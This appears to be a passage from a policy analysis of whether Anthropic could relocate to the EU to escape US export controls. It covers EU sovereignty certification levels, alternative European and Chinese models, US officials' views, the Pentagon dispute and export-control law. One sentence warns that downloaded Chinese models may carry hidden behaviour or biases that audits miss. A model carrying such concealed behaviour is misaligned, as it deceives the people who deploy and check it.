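The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the criteria for each level. They can be used to test one version of Pröll's idea, in which Anthropic sets up a European subsidiary and serves Claude from there.

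An American lab in Europe would probably qualify for Level 1. The provider must have an establishment in the EU and keep its infrastructure and customers' data there, unless the public body asks otherwise. It assesses itself and sends the evidence to a national authority. A foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Anthropic's promise in June to work with Washington on security risks might raise questions about that guarantee, but reporting malicious activity is different from handing over unexploited flaws.

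The subsidiary could reach Level 2 only if it could withstand its parent company. Independent auditors would check that it had offices, permanent staff, and its banking and accounting in the EU. A sales office alone would not be enough. Everyone who delivers, runs or secures the service would have to work in the EU, though the researchers who train the model could stay in San Francisco.

The hardest test concerns foreign control. The subsidiary would have to show that it has legal, technical and organisational measures to prevent a country outside the EU from disrupting the service. It would also have to show that its parent could not make it comply with foreign sanctions, embargoes or "equivalent legal or administrative measures" that EU or national law does not accept. The June order looks like such a measure. To pass, the subsidiary would need at least its own copy of the weights and the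 freedom to keep using it even if the US government objected, which US law may or may not allow. A subsidiary that only passed requests on to American servers would fail.

**An American lab's subsidiary could not qualify for Level 3 unless the Commission makes an exception for the United States.** Level 3 providers must be free of foreign control. The draft takes its definition of control from the EU's defence fund regulation, which defines it as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. Auditors would trace shareholders up to the ultimate owners and examine who appoints the board, who can veto decisions, and whether money or contracts give an outsider influence. A subsidiary owned by Anthropic would fail the ownership check. A Level 3 provider's operating staff would also have to be EU citizens.

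The Commission could open level 3 to companies from a foreign country that meets six conditions. Two of the conditions rule out what happened in June: the country must have no measures that can force a provider to disrupt its service, and none that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The Commerce Department lifted its order but kept the power to reimpose it, so the Commission would find it hard to approve the United States while that power remains.

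An American lab in Europe would not qualify for Level 4, which makes no exception for friendly countries. The provider must also show that no foreign company has effective control over the design, maintenance or future development of its software.

William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* concludes that what a provider can satisfy depends "less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home jurisdiction". That is right for levels 3 and 4, but engineering still matters a good deal at level 2, because the subsidiary has to be able to run the model alone.

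Moving Anthropic's headquarters to Europe would not settle the matter either. Auditors would still look at the shareholders, and from level 2 upwards, a European parent company must keep itself legally, technically and organisationally separate from any subsidiary outside the EU. If most of the researchers who make Anthropic's product stayed in California, the new parent would have to separate itself from them.

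Anthropic might do better to license Claude's weights to a European cloud company, which would run the model on its own machines. At levels 2 and 3, a European provider may use foreign software if it blocks remote features that could disrupt the service, has the security-relevant parts audited, and has a plan for replacing the software if a foreign government restricts it. If auditors treated a model's weights as such software, Claude could reach level 3 through a European operator but not through Anthropic's own subsidiary. CISPE would presumably see this as a version of the loophole it wants to close. Anthropic would also have to trust another company with its most valuable asset, and would need the US government's permission if an order like the one in June were in force.

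### How much the law would change, and when

Even a strict law would leave American labs a large market. The Commission expects most public services will not need the highest levels. A public body could also buy an unapproved service if no adequate approved one existed, a recent tender had drawn no suitable offers, or compliance would cost too much. A hospital that could show it needed a frontier model might rely on the first exception until Europe had such a model.

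Under the draft, public buyers of innovative cloud services or AI systems would also have to give some credit for a supplier's contribution to Europe's technology industry. The suggested maximum is 15 points out of 120, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a law firm's analysis. That could decide a close contest, but it would not be enough for a much worse European model to win. An American lab would also earn credit for doing research in Europe.

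Some supporters of European technology consider the draft too weak. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the group Open Future, Irion and Warso (2026) argue that it is "likely to preserve the status quo". They think the Commission describes a problem of sovereignty but treats it as one of information security. American suppliers and their allies object to the draft for the opposite reason. Peters (2026) gives the reaction of the technology industry association CCIA in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*.

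The draft is still a proposal, according to EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated on 18 November. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on a text. The briefing describes the same split, with several EU groups supporting the draft and mostly non-EU groups calling it discriminatory. A week before that update, members of the Parliament said the law should give Europe greater control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

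The criteria could therefore change, and they will not protect anyone soon. Even if the law entered into force on 1 January 2027, it would apply only from January 2028. A ministry that then had to change supplier could take up to 12 more months to do so.

### Mistral and the gap in capability

Owning a model guarantees access only to that model, so the case for European ownership depends heavily on how good European models are. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and no European developer has one as good. The usual European candidate is the French company Mistral. The Next Web describes it as "positioned as Europe's answer to the American labs", but this refers to its political role and doesn't address the quality of its models.

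The June outage gives a rough idea of how much a gap in capability would matter, since customers who lost Fable 5 only had to fall back on Opus 4.8. Unless Mistral's best model is at least as good as Opus 4.8, customers who switch to it permanently give up more capability than they lost in June, when the outage alarmed Europe. In return, they are protected against an outage that has so far lasted less than three weeks.

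How much users would notice a weaker model depends on the work. It may be adequate for summarising a file or drafting a letter, but in cybersecurity, where Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8, even a modest lag can matter a great deal. A ministry could sensibly choose a European model for its correspondence and an American one for finding flaws in its networks.

Austria has a small effort of its own in Ablatic AI, a company founded in 2025 at Johannes Kepler University in Linz. It is developing Talos, a language model for banks, insurers and other businesses. APA-OTS's *JKU-Spin-off Ablatic AI entwickelt europäisches KI-Sprachmodell für Unternehmen* (2026), the announcement of 14 August, says that more than 100 companies had tried the model and that it would launch at the end of the month. The company develops Talos on European public supercomputers and runs it in data centres in Austria and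 elsewhere in Europe.

Ablatic's founders also say that existing European models often fall short in demanding business uses. This claim helps them sell their own product, but it is still a notable admission from a company that wants customers to buy European. The August announcement included no benchmark results for Talos but promised them for the launch. Talos is not intended to replace Anthropic, but its advertised data protection, transparency and European control may be enough for a bank that mainly wants to keep its data in Europe.

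### Chinese models on European machines

A European company that wants both control and a strong model could run a Chinese model on its own computers, as Xiaoyin Qu has suggested. Some Chinese models are good enough for difficult work. Kimi K2.7, for example, matched Fable 5 at finding the software flaws behind the June order.

The Decoder objected that using Chinese models would replace dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing. Qu sees a larger danger, but to the United States, because China could dominate both models and chips if its models gained market share and ran best on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. European users would then find it harder to switch away from Chinese technology.

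However, nobody can recall downloaded weights, and a new licence would normally apply to new releases, not to copies users already hold under an older, permissive one. In the hospital example, a Chinese model on the hospital's own servers would keep working even if Washington or Beijing ordered a cutoff. On that one test, it matches a European-owned model and beats an American service that depends on servers abroad.

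If Chinese labs stopped publishing their models, Europeans could keep using the ones they had already downloaded. But those models would fall further behind each month, and Europeans would need their own researchers to improve them. A model on a disconnected server can't send data to China, but its training may have given it political biases or hidden behaviour, and an audit of the source code would reveal little about either.

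The Commission's draft would let a European provider use open-source software at levels 2 and 3 if it blocked remote features that might disrupt the service. Level 4 would be much harder for a Chinese model, because a European team would have to take over its development. That distinction seems reasonable, because a downloaded model is a good emergency reserve and may suit a lot of everyday work, but it doesn't give Europe the ability to develop new models.

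### Austria's answer: building takes too long

The best Austrian reply to the ownership view is that Anthropic already has the model Europeans want to use now, while a European alternative would probably take years. On 3 June Pröll told the Federal Council that it would be "illusory" to expect a complete switch to sovereign alternatives overnight, and that three to five years was realistic for individual systems. A European lab equal to Anthropic would presumably take longer, if it succeeded at all. The Commission aims to have the most critical public services running on sovereign cloud and AI by 2035.

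Pröll did not make this argument in the published passages of his letter, but it is a strong argument against relying on a future European champion to answer the next American order. It is weaker as an argument for inviting Anthropic, because moving a lab, or enough of one to pass the Commission's level 2, would also take a long time. Five months after the letter, there was no sign that anyone had begun. The June restrictions ended in 18 days, faster than any company could have moved.

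Austria is also less exposed to an American cut-off than the urgency of its effort suggests. In May, the government began giving federal employees GovGPT, an AI assistant that runs in the state's own computing centre. Pröll called the infrastructure "entirely in Austrian hands", though in that speech he did not say whose model it used. If the model's weights are stored there too, officials could keep using GovGPT to draft letters and summarise files during another cut-off. But they can't yet get a model as capable as Fable 5 from a machine in Vienna, and Pröll was trying to secure access to one.

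## How Washington and the AI companies see a move to Europe

For Pröll's idea to work, Anthropic must agree to it and the US government must at least tolerate it. Neither appears to have answered him publicly. The best guide to their views is how they behaved in other disputes in 2026, including those with each other.

### Why Washington treats the best models as a security matter

President Trump set out the official policy in an executive order on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ten days before the order of 12 June. He wrote that advanced AI makes the country stronger but raises new national security questions, and he promised to improve security and "our global AI dominance". Under the 2 June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of government networks, uses a classified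 test of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government early access to these models, and those who do can work with officials to choose which trusted partners get them next. Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The focus on hacking explains much of the policy. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, so it matters who gets it first. On the night of the June order, an administration official said the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own security systems, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

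Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report. Diversion means that a product sold to a permitted customer ends up with a forbidden one. That is presumably why an order aimed at China and Russia also covered Austria, since forbidden users could get access through an account in an allied country.

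Officials may also have worried that the model weights would be stolen. Insurance Journal (2026) links the order to growing concern in Washington about insider threats at AI companies. It also describes a broader shift in the United States, which spent decades spreading its technology abroad as a diplomatic and economic tool and now increasingly tries to keep it at home.

The administration also blamed Anthropic's conduct for the export controls. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that a senior official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes another official on the company's "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no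 details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. All these accounts come from anonymous, interested parties, so they do not settle who behaved badly.

If the government's account is right, though, Washington was disciplining an uncooperative company, and Europeans lost access as a side effect. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in Trump's executive order, S&P Global reported. A lab that wants to serve Europeans without interruption therefore has a strong reason to stay on good terms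 with Washington, wherever its offices are.

Many Americans think the policy harms American interests. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to Lutnick that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws, but not uniquely good. They said the order had taken the models away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. In August five Democratic senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that sudden cut-offs could push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the June order. An article for Brookings compares the order with the 2013 revelations about American surveillance, which led European customers to look for suppliers outside the United States.

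Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, doubts that such losses will make the Trump administration reconsider. He told Axios that no other country, including China, is close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to have that effect, according to *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). If he is right, European displeasure alone puts little pressure on the administration.

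### What officials have said about Europe and about labs leaving

Trump has mainly described Europe as lagging behind. "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot," he told Axios, and said Europe was losing its way in business. His spokesman Kush Desai was gentler in June, saying the government was weighing innovation against security concerns that affected both the United States and its allies. Desai also said Trump was committed to American technological dominance.

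In practice, the administration wants Europe as a partner on terms Washington sets. In late June, while the restrictions were in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other inputs for AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that an EU delegation was also in the United States to plan a regular technology dialogue, expected to cover frontier models. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said EU legislation was not up for negotiation.

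No US official appears to have commented publicly on Pröll's letter or on what would happen if a frontier lab tried to leave the United States. The view that Washington would block or punish a move is therefore conjecture, although there are good arguments for it.

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* makes the fullest case. Redwood, an AI safety research group, compares a lab's departure to the arms maker Lockheed Martin announcing that it was moving to Canada. It argues that the president already has the legal powers to stop such a move, and would want to use them. As signs of political will it cites:

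- the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls AI dominance a national security imperative;
- the government's purchase of a tenth of the chipmaker Intel;
- a Biden-era rule, since rescinded, that required companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States.

Redwood expects the US government to resist even a move to an allied country, because it would lose influence over both the lab and the ally. Treffpunkt Europa adds that a "Europeanised" Anthropic could lose the Nvidia chips and American cloud services it depends on.

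The June order makes this more believable, since the Commerce Department restricted a product only three days after its launch. But Redwood is describing a company that leaves to escape American control. American labs have opened offices in London and Munich without any known attempt to stop them. Redwood concedes that the current administration has been relaxed about exporting chips, but argues that chip sales earn money for American companies, whereas a departing lab would take its business with it.

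Washington has little reason to object to a European office that an American parent company still controls, but such an office would not have helped Europeans in June. A European Anthropic that could ignore the Commerce Department would meet Pröll's aim, but it would also give the department the most reason to stop it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Pröll's hope that Anthropic might welcome an invitation rests partly on the company's quarrel with the US military. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which at first accepted the company's limits on how the military could use Claude. A Pentagon strategy memorandum from January 2026 changed the department's approach to contractors, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026).

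The Pentagon then wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. On 26 February, a day before a deadline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the department's latest offer. "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," he wrote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Rejects Latest Pentagon Offer, Escalating AI Feud* (2026).

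Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The label restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. CGTN (2026) reported that the Pentagon had never publicly given the label to an American company.

The government says that elected leaders and commanders must control military operations, and that a technology company cannot have a veto. Anthropic says that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's powers. Because the department had relied on two separate laws, the company sued in two courts, and it got two different answers:

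- In late August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that one designation was unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had gone on seeking work with Anthropic after applying the label, which did not suggest a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).
- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

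The appeals court's ruling left the Pentagon's restrictions under the second law in place. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering a further challenge, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The dispute gave Anthropic a real grievance but did not cut it off from the government. In April, with the lawsuits under way, Amodei met Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, at the White House. A spokesperson called the meeting productive and constructive, AFP reported in The News. The company was working with other departments while it fought one, so it has a reason to stay in the United States and argue its case.

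### What Anthropic says it wants

Anthropic has published no known reply to Austria. Its public statements suggest that it wants better rules in the United States, and none mentions moving elsewhere. Anthropic objected to the order that led it to shut down Fable 5 in June, but it obeyed the same night and asked for a fair process under American law.

The company has also worked to present itself as a supporter of American leadership in AI. In October 2025, after criticism from Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, Amodei published a post on how far Anthropic agreed with the administration. He pointed to its federal contracts and its support for Trump's AI plans, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). After the August court victory, a spokesperson said that Anthropic remained focused on working with the government on national security "so all Americans benefit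 from this technology".

When the Commerce Department lifted the June order, Anthropic promised even closer cooperation with the government. It would provide models and safeguards for the government to test before release, share information on misuse, and set aside resources for joint research, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A company preparing to leave would have had little reason to offer this much.

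Anthropic made these statements when it needed the government's goodwill, so they may not reflect everything its leaders think. But even after two serious clashes with Washington in four months, it responded to the pressure by suing, negotiating and offering more access.

### What holds the company in America and what draws it to Europe

Anthropic's American ties would be hard to replace:

- **Computing power.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds carry Claude, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, Redwood Research writes. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic.
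- **Government work.** In 2025 Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top-secret work through Amazon's government cloud, according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*. The Pentagon's designation has put part of this business at risk.
- **Other customers.** Anthropic sells to American companies and public bodies. Californian state and local agencies, for example, get Claude at half price.
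- **Investors.** By mid-June 2026 Anthropic had filed confidentially for an initial public offering in the United States, iTnews reported. Investors would probably pay less for shares in a company at odds with its own government.
- **Influence.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reviewed and edited a draft of the government's voluntary testing scheme in late July, Fortune (2026) reported. The administration announced in August that it had finished the scheme but did not publish it.

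Europe's main attraction is revenue, but Anthropic can earn that money from San Francisco as long as Washington lets it sell abroad. The June order threatened those sales, which gave the company a commercial reason to resist such orders, but not necessarily to move.

Anthropic's largest known European workforce is in Britain, outside the EU. According to AI News, it had about 200 employees there in spring 2026 and had appointed former prime minister Rishi Sunak as a senior adviser the year before. In November 2025 it announced offices in Munich and Paris, adding to those in London, Dublin and Zurich. It has not given comparable staff numbers for each office.

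The British government tried to attract Anthropic before Pröll did, and its offer was more specific. Officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology worked on proposals for a larger London office and a dual stock listing in London and New York. The prime minister's office supported the plans, and officials expected to present them to Amodei during a visit in late May, according to National Technology News' *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute*, which cites the Financial Times.

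The British plan would have required less of Anthropic than moving its headquarters. The company could have accepted all of it while staying American, and Washington would have had little to object to. AI News pointed out that a dual listing would also make it easier for European institutions to buy shares. That could be one form of the "participation" Pröll asked for.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

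Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have answered Austria, and they had no particular reason to, since Pröll addressed his invitation to Anthropic. Both already have important operations in Europe. OpenAI committed to making London its largest research hub outside the United States, according to *London Is Coming for Anthropic*, and it came to Munich before Anthropic did.

OpenAI did object to the June order. The State of AI, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued forcefully with the government because staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere in the world. An order that bars foreign employees from their own lab's models could make it harder to recruit and keep them. Europe might benefit if they looked for work closer to home, but Kwon was asking Washington to make it easier for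 them to work in America.

Google DeepMind is the closest example of what Pröll wants. Its founders started it in London in 2010, and it still has its headquarters there, although Google bought it in 2014. It shows that a lab can do first-rate research outside the United States and that an American owner does not have to move it to California. Britain gets skilled jobs, experienced researchers and a company its ministers can easily visit.

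But DeepMind belongs to Google, an American company. Washington has not ordered Google to withhold its Gemini models from foreigners, so nobody has tested whether DeepMind's London base would make a difference. In June, Britain lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, even though it was home to DeepMind's headquarters and about 200 Anthropic employees. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were trying out.

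Britain had one advantage over most of Europe because its AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, alongside the US government and private testers. The institute could offer expertise that Anthropic wanted, and in return it saw the model early. A government can make that kind of arrangement without hosting a lab's headquarters, but it has to pay for a team good enough to be useful.

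### When the lab itself limits access

In April 2026, before the June order, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to sell it to the public because of its hacking ability. It gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing and offered to help the US government defend itself against such models, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

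Some European organisations gained access to Mythos through Glasswing, but the European Commission was still waiting almost three months after the model's announcement. On 1 July, the day after Washington lifted its controls, Regnier said the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about access. By then Anthropic planned to admit 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing.

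The June order can explain only the last part of that wait. From April until 12 June, the decision about who could use Mythos Preview was primarily Anthropic's. After the order, the company's choices became harder to separate from the government's, because Anthropic was coordinating with officials over which Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

Anthropic's decision to hold back a model it considered too dangerous to release weakens Pröll's promise of guaranteed access, for reasons unrelated to American law. If Anthropic had moved its staff, servers and weights to Vienna in 2025, and Washington had no power over it, it would still have built the model and would probably still have kept it from most customers. Pröll praised Anthropic for putting safety ahead of speed, and that priority led it to hold the model back. A European government that wants this kind of lab has to accept that the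 lab will sometimes refuse to sell its models.

A lab based in Europe might still give more European organisations access. Anthropic had to choose which defenders to trust, and a company that worked every day with Austrian hospitals or German power grids might have chosen more of them. European authorities would also find it easier to lobby managers who lived nearby. These advantages would make access more likely but would not guarantee it. A guarantee would require a contract or law obliging the lab to serve certain public bodies, with rules for models too dangerous for general release. The published passages of Pröll's letter do not propose either.

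While the Commission waited for Mythos, it got some of what it needed more simply, through access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model from OpenAI. Having a second supplier helped when one company refused access, but it would not have protected the Commission against a US order covering both, because OpenAI is also American. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew the same lesson from the June shutdown, saying that it is "never a good idea to have one option".

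## Whether a base in the EU would escape US export controls

Whether a European base would protect access depends mostly on where the company trained its model, and much less on where it has its headquarters. American export rules still apply to an American product after it leaves the country, whoever owns it. If Anthropic trained a model in California and ran it from Vienna, the Commerce Department would still have authority over the weights. The department would find it much harder to control a model that a European company had trained in Europe, although it tried to do so with a rule it wrote in January 2025.

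### How the rules work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. An item is "subject to" the regulations if the bureau has authority over it. Whether a particular transaction needs a licence is a separate question, and many items subject to the regulations can be exported without one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers everything inside the United States, "all U.S. origin items wherever located", and foreign products that contain enough controlled American material. The threshold is usually 25% of the product's value, but it is 10% for sales to a few countries such as Iran and Cuba, and any amount is enough for certain sensitive items. Software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction are exempt, so model weights that an American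 company posts for everyone to download are probably outside the bureau's authority.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* defines an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. Copying a model's weights from a data centre in Oregon to one in Vienna would count. A deemed export would also count. It covers the release of technology or source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

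A re-export happens when someone sends the item on from one foreign country to another, for example from Austria to Germany. The Bureau of Industry and Security also recognises deemed re-exports. If an Austrian subsidiary showed controlled American technology to a Brazilian engineer in Vienna, the law would treat that as sending it to Brazil. Moving an item to a new user within one foreign country is an in-country transfer, and the bureau can require a licence for that too.

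Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or receives it in speech or writing. Handing over a password that leads to such a release requires the same permission as the export itself.

Most licence requirements come from public lists of products and destinations, but the bureau can also impose one by writing privately to a single company. These "is-informed" letters take effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it published a wider rule.

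Two further powers reach beyond American products. One applies to Americans, even abroad. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* forbids them to support certain activities without a licence, including work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and work for the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries. This would bind an American engineer employed by an Austrian company in Vienna. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) made clear that the restriction applies even when the product involved is not under US rules. The bureau's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending it to other military users and to civilian intelligence services, but neither the existing list nor the proposed one includes work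 such as helping an Austrian hospital summarise patient records.

The other power covers some products made abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the US can control a foreign-made product if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a direct product. This lets the US restrict chips that a Taiwanese factory makes with American machines. But in the November 2024 text, each rule also requires a particular destination, use or buyer. The rule for advanced AI chips mainly concerns China and other restricted countries, and companies with headquarters there. An ordinary sale to a customer in Linz would not trigger any of the rules.

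In January 2025, the Biden administration went further with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to any country, including allies, because the bureau saw some risk of theft even there. It also covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and does not enforce it.

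### What the June order rested on

Part of the legal basis is known because Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, in which Mayer Brown identifies two provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the bureau send an individual notice when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence user.

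That second provision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a few countries under wider US embargoes. Austria is not on the list, but Lutnick applied the provision to every foreign person in the world.

The letter covered exports, re-exports, in-country transfers and deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News. This matters for Pröll's idea because the department had already claimed authority over copies of the models moving between or within European countries. There is no sign that the department relied on the limits on American persons or on the foreign-product rules, which it did not need because Anthropic had made both models in the United States.

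It remains disputed whether a person who merely uses a model receives an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and access to the running model. He considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. Dangerous answers might count as "technology" if they contained information necessary to develop or use something already controlled, such as software for cyberattacks. That theory would cover some answers, but not a summary of a meeting.

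A ban on all access therefore needs a broader argument. Harvard Law Review suggests that the department might point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, access looks a little like handing over the model. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because the bureau wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The rules also exempt object code from deemed exports, even though people can, with effort, work backwards from it to source code.

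The bureau's own past advice supports the same conclusion. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote use, which suggests that the bureau does not already have it. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

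Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department lifted the controls a week later, and no court is known to have settled the question.

If remote use is not an export, Anthropic can serve customers in Linz from California, and the US government has no power under these rules to stop it. A court ruling or an Act of Congress to that effect would help European customers more than an office in Vienna would. Sending the model weights to Europe, however, is an export under any reading of the rules. If Anthropic moved its models to European servers for safety, it would replace a transaction that the bureau may have no right to control with one that it clearly can.

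### The same order against four kinds of European base

Suppose the Commerce Department repeats the June order, with the same wording, for a new model from the lab. Whether a machine-tool company in Linz could keep using that model would depend on what the lab has built in Europe.

| Form of base | Where the weights are | Who made the model | Who employs the staff | Whose chips | Would the order bind? |
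|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office in Vienna | United States | Anthropic in California | Local office employs sales staff, parent employs the rest | American, in US data centres | Yes |
| EU subsidiary running models on European servers | A copy in the EU | Anthropic in California | Subsidiary employs operators, parent employs researchers | American designs, in Europe | Yes in practice, with some room for legal argument |
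| European lab training its own models | EU | The European lab | The lab, probably including some Americans | American designs, in Europe | Not as written, but a new rule might |
| Parent company moved to the EU | United States at first | Anthropic in California | Mostly the American subsidiary | American, mostly in US data centres | Yes, until it trains new models in Europe |

A sales office in the EU would not exempt a lab from US export controls, just as Anthropic's move into Munich did not help German customers in June. The office's staff could sign a contract with a company in Linz, but they could not keep the service running if the controls cut it off.

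Anthropic could probably copy its weights to a subsidiary's own servers in Vienna today without a licence, since the department doesn't enforce the 2025 rule and no order is in force. The officials who wrote that rule accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law firm's summary, lists the destinations for which the bureau would have presumed approval of a licence. The list includes Germany, France, Ireland and the Netherlands but not Austria, so an application to send weights to Vienna would have started from a presumption of denial. If Washington revived the list, Pröll would have more success asking for servers in Munich than in Vienna.

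Once the order arrived, the subsidiary could reasonably argue that the weights are already in Vienna and that answering a question from Linz does not move them. But the weights remain an American item, and the department treated access as a transfer in June. Anthropic in San Francisco appoints the subsidiary's managers and would face criminal penalties if it helped the subsidiary carry on, so the managers would almost certainly switch the model off and dispute the order later.

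European law could conflict with the American controls. Since 1996 the EU has had a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, mainly those on Cuba and Iran. The EU could try something similar for AI. The subsidiary would then face penalties in Europe for obeying the American order and in America for ignoring it, which would undermine the legal certainty it had been offered. An American lab would face the same problem in reaching level 2 of the Commission's draft cloud law.

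The third case, a European company that trains its own model in Europe, is the only one that the June wording would not normally cover. The notice that Lutnick used applies to items "subject to" the regulations, and weights trained in Austria by an Austrian company are not of US origin. They would be covered only if they contained enough controlled American software or technology, or if they fell under a foreign-product rule, and those rules apply to particular destinations and buyers.

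The most obvious way for the US to control a lab in the EU is through the lab's use of American chips. The 2025 rule would have used them to bring European-trained weights under US control, and the department could write another like it. Officials thought they needed a new rule, which suggests that the old ones did not reach that far. Even the 2025 rule controlled only the movement of weights. A lab that kept its weights in Vienna and served customers over the internet would not have been moving them, unless remote use also counted.

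The US could also restrict the lab through its American employees. The bureau can notify American persons individually that they need a licence because their work could support a forbidden use. Officials who were willing to stretch a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to cover the whole world might stretch this one too, and tell American engineers in Vienna to stop work on a powerful hacking model. The lab could keep serving Linz without them, but it might find the next model harder to build.

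Moving Anthropic's parent company sounds like the most thorough answer and, on the day of the move, achieves the least. The model would still be American, and so would most of the people and computers. The new parent would also count as a foreign person. **Under the June wording, an Austrian Anthropic would have needed a US licence for its own American subsidiary to give it access to its own model.**

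### What moving the parent would take

A company usually moves its seat out of the United States by creating a new company abroad, which acquires the American one. Shareholders exchange their old shares for shares in the new company. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a merger of this kind normally needs the approval of the board and of holders of a majority of the voting shares. The board would have to explain why shareholders should accept the cost and a dispute with the US government. Austria's request would not be a sufficient reason, particularly while Austria had named no sum of money.

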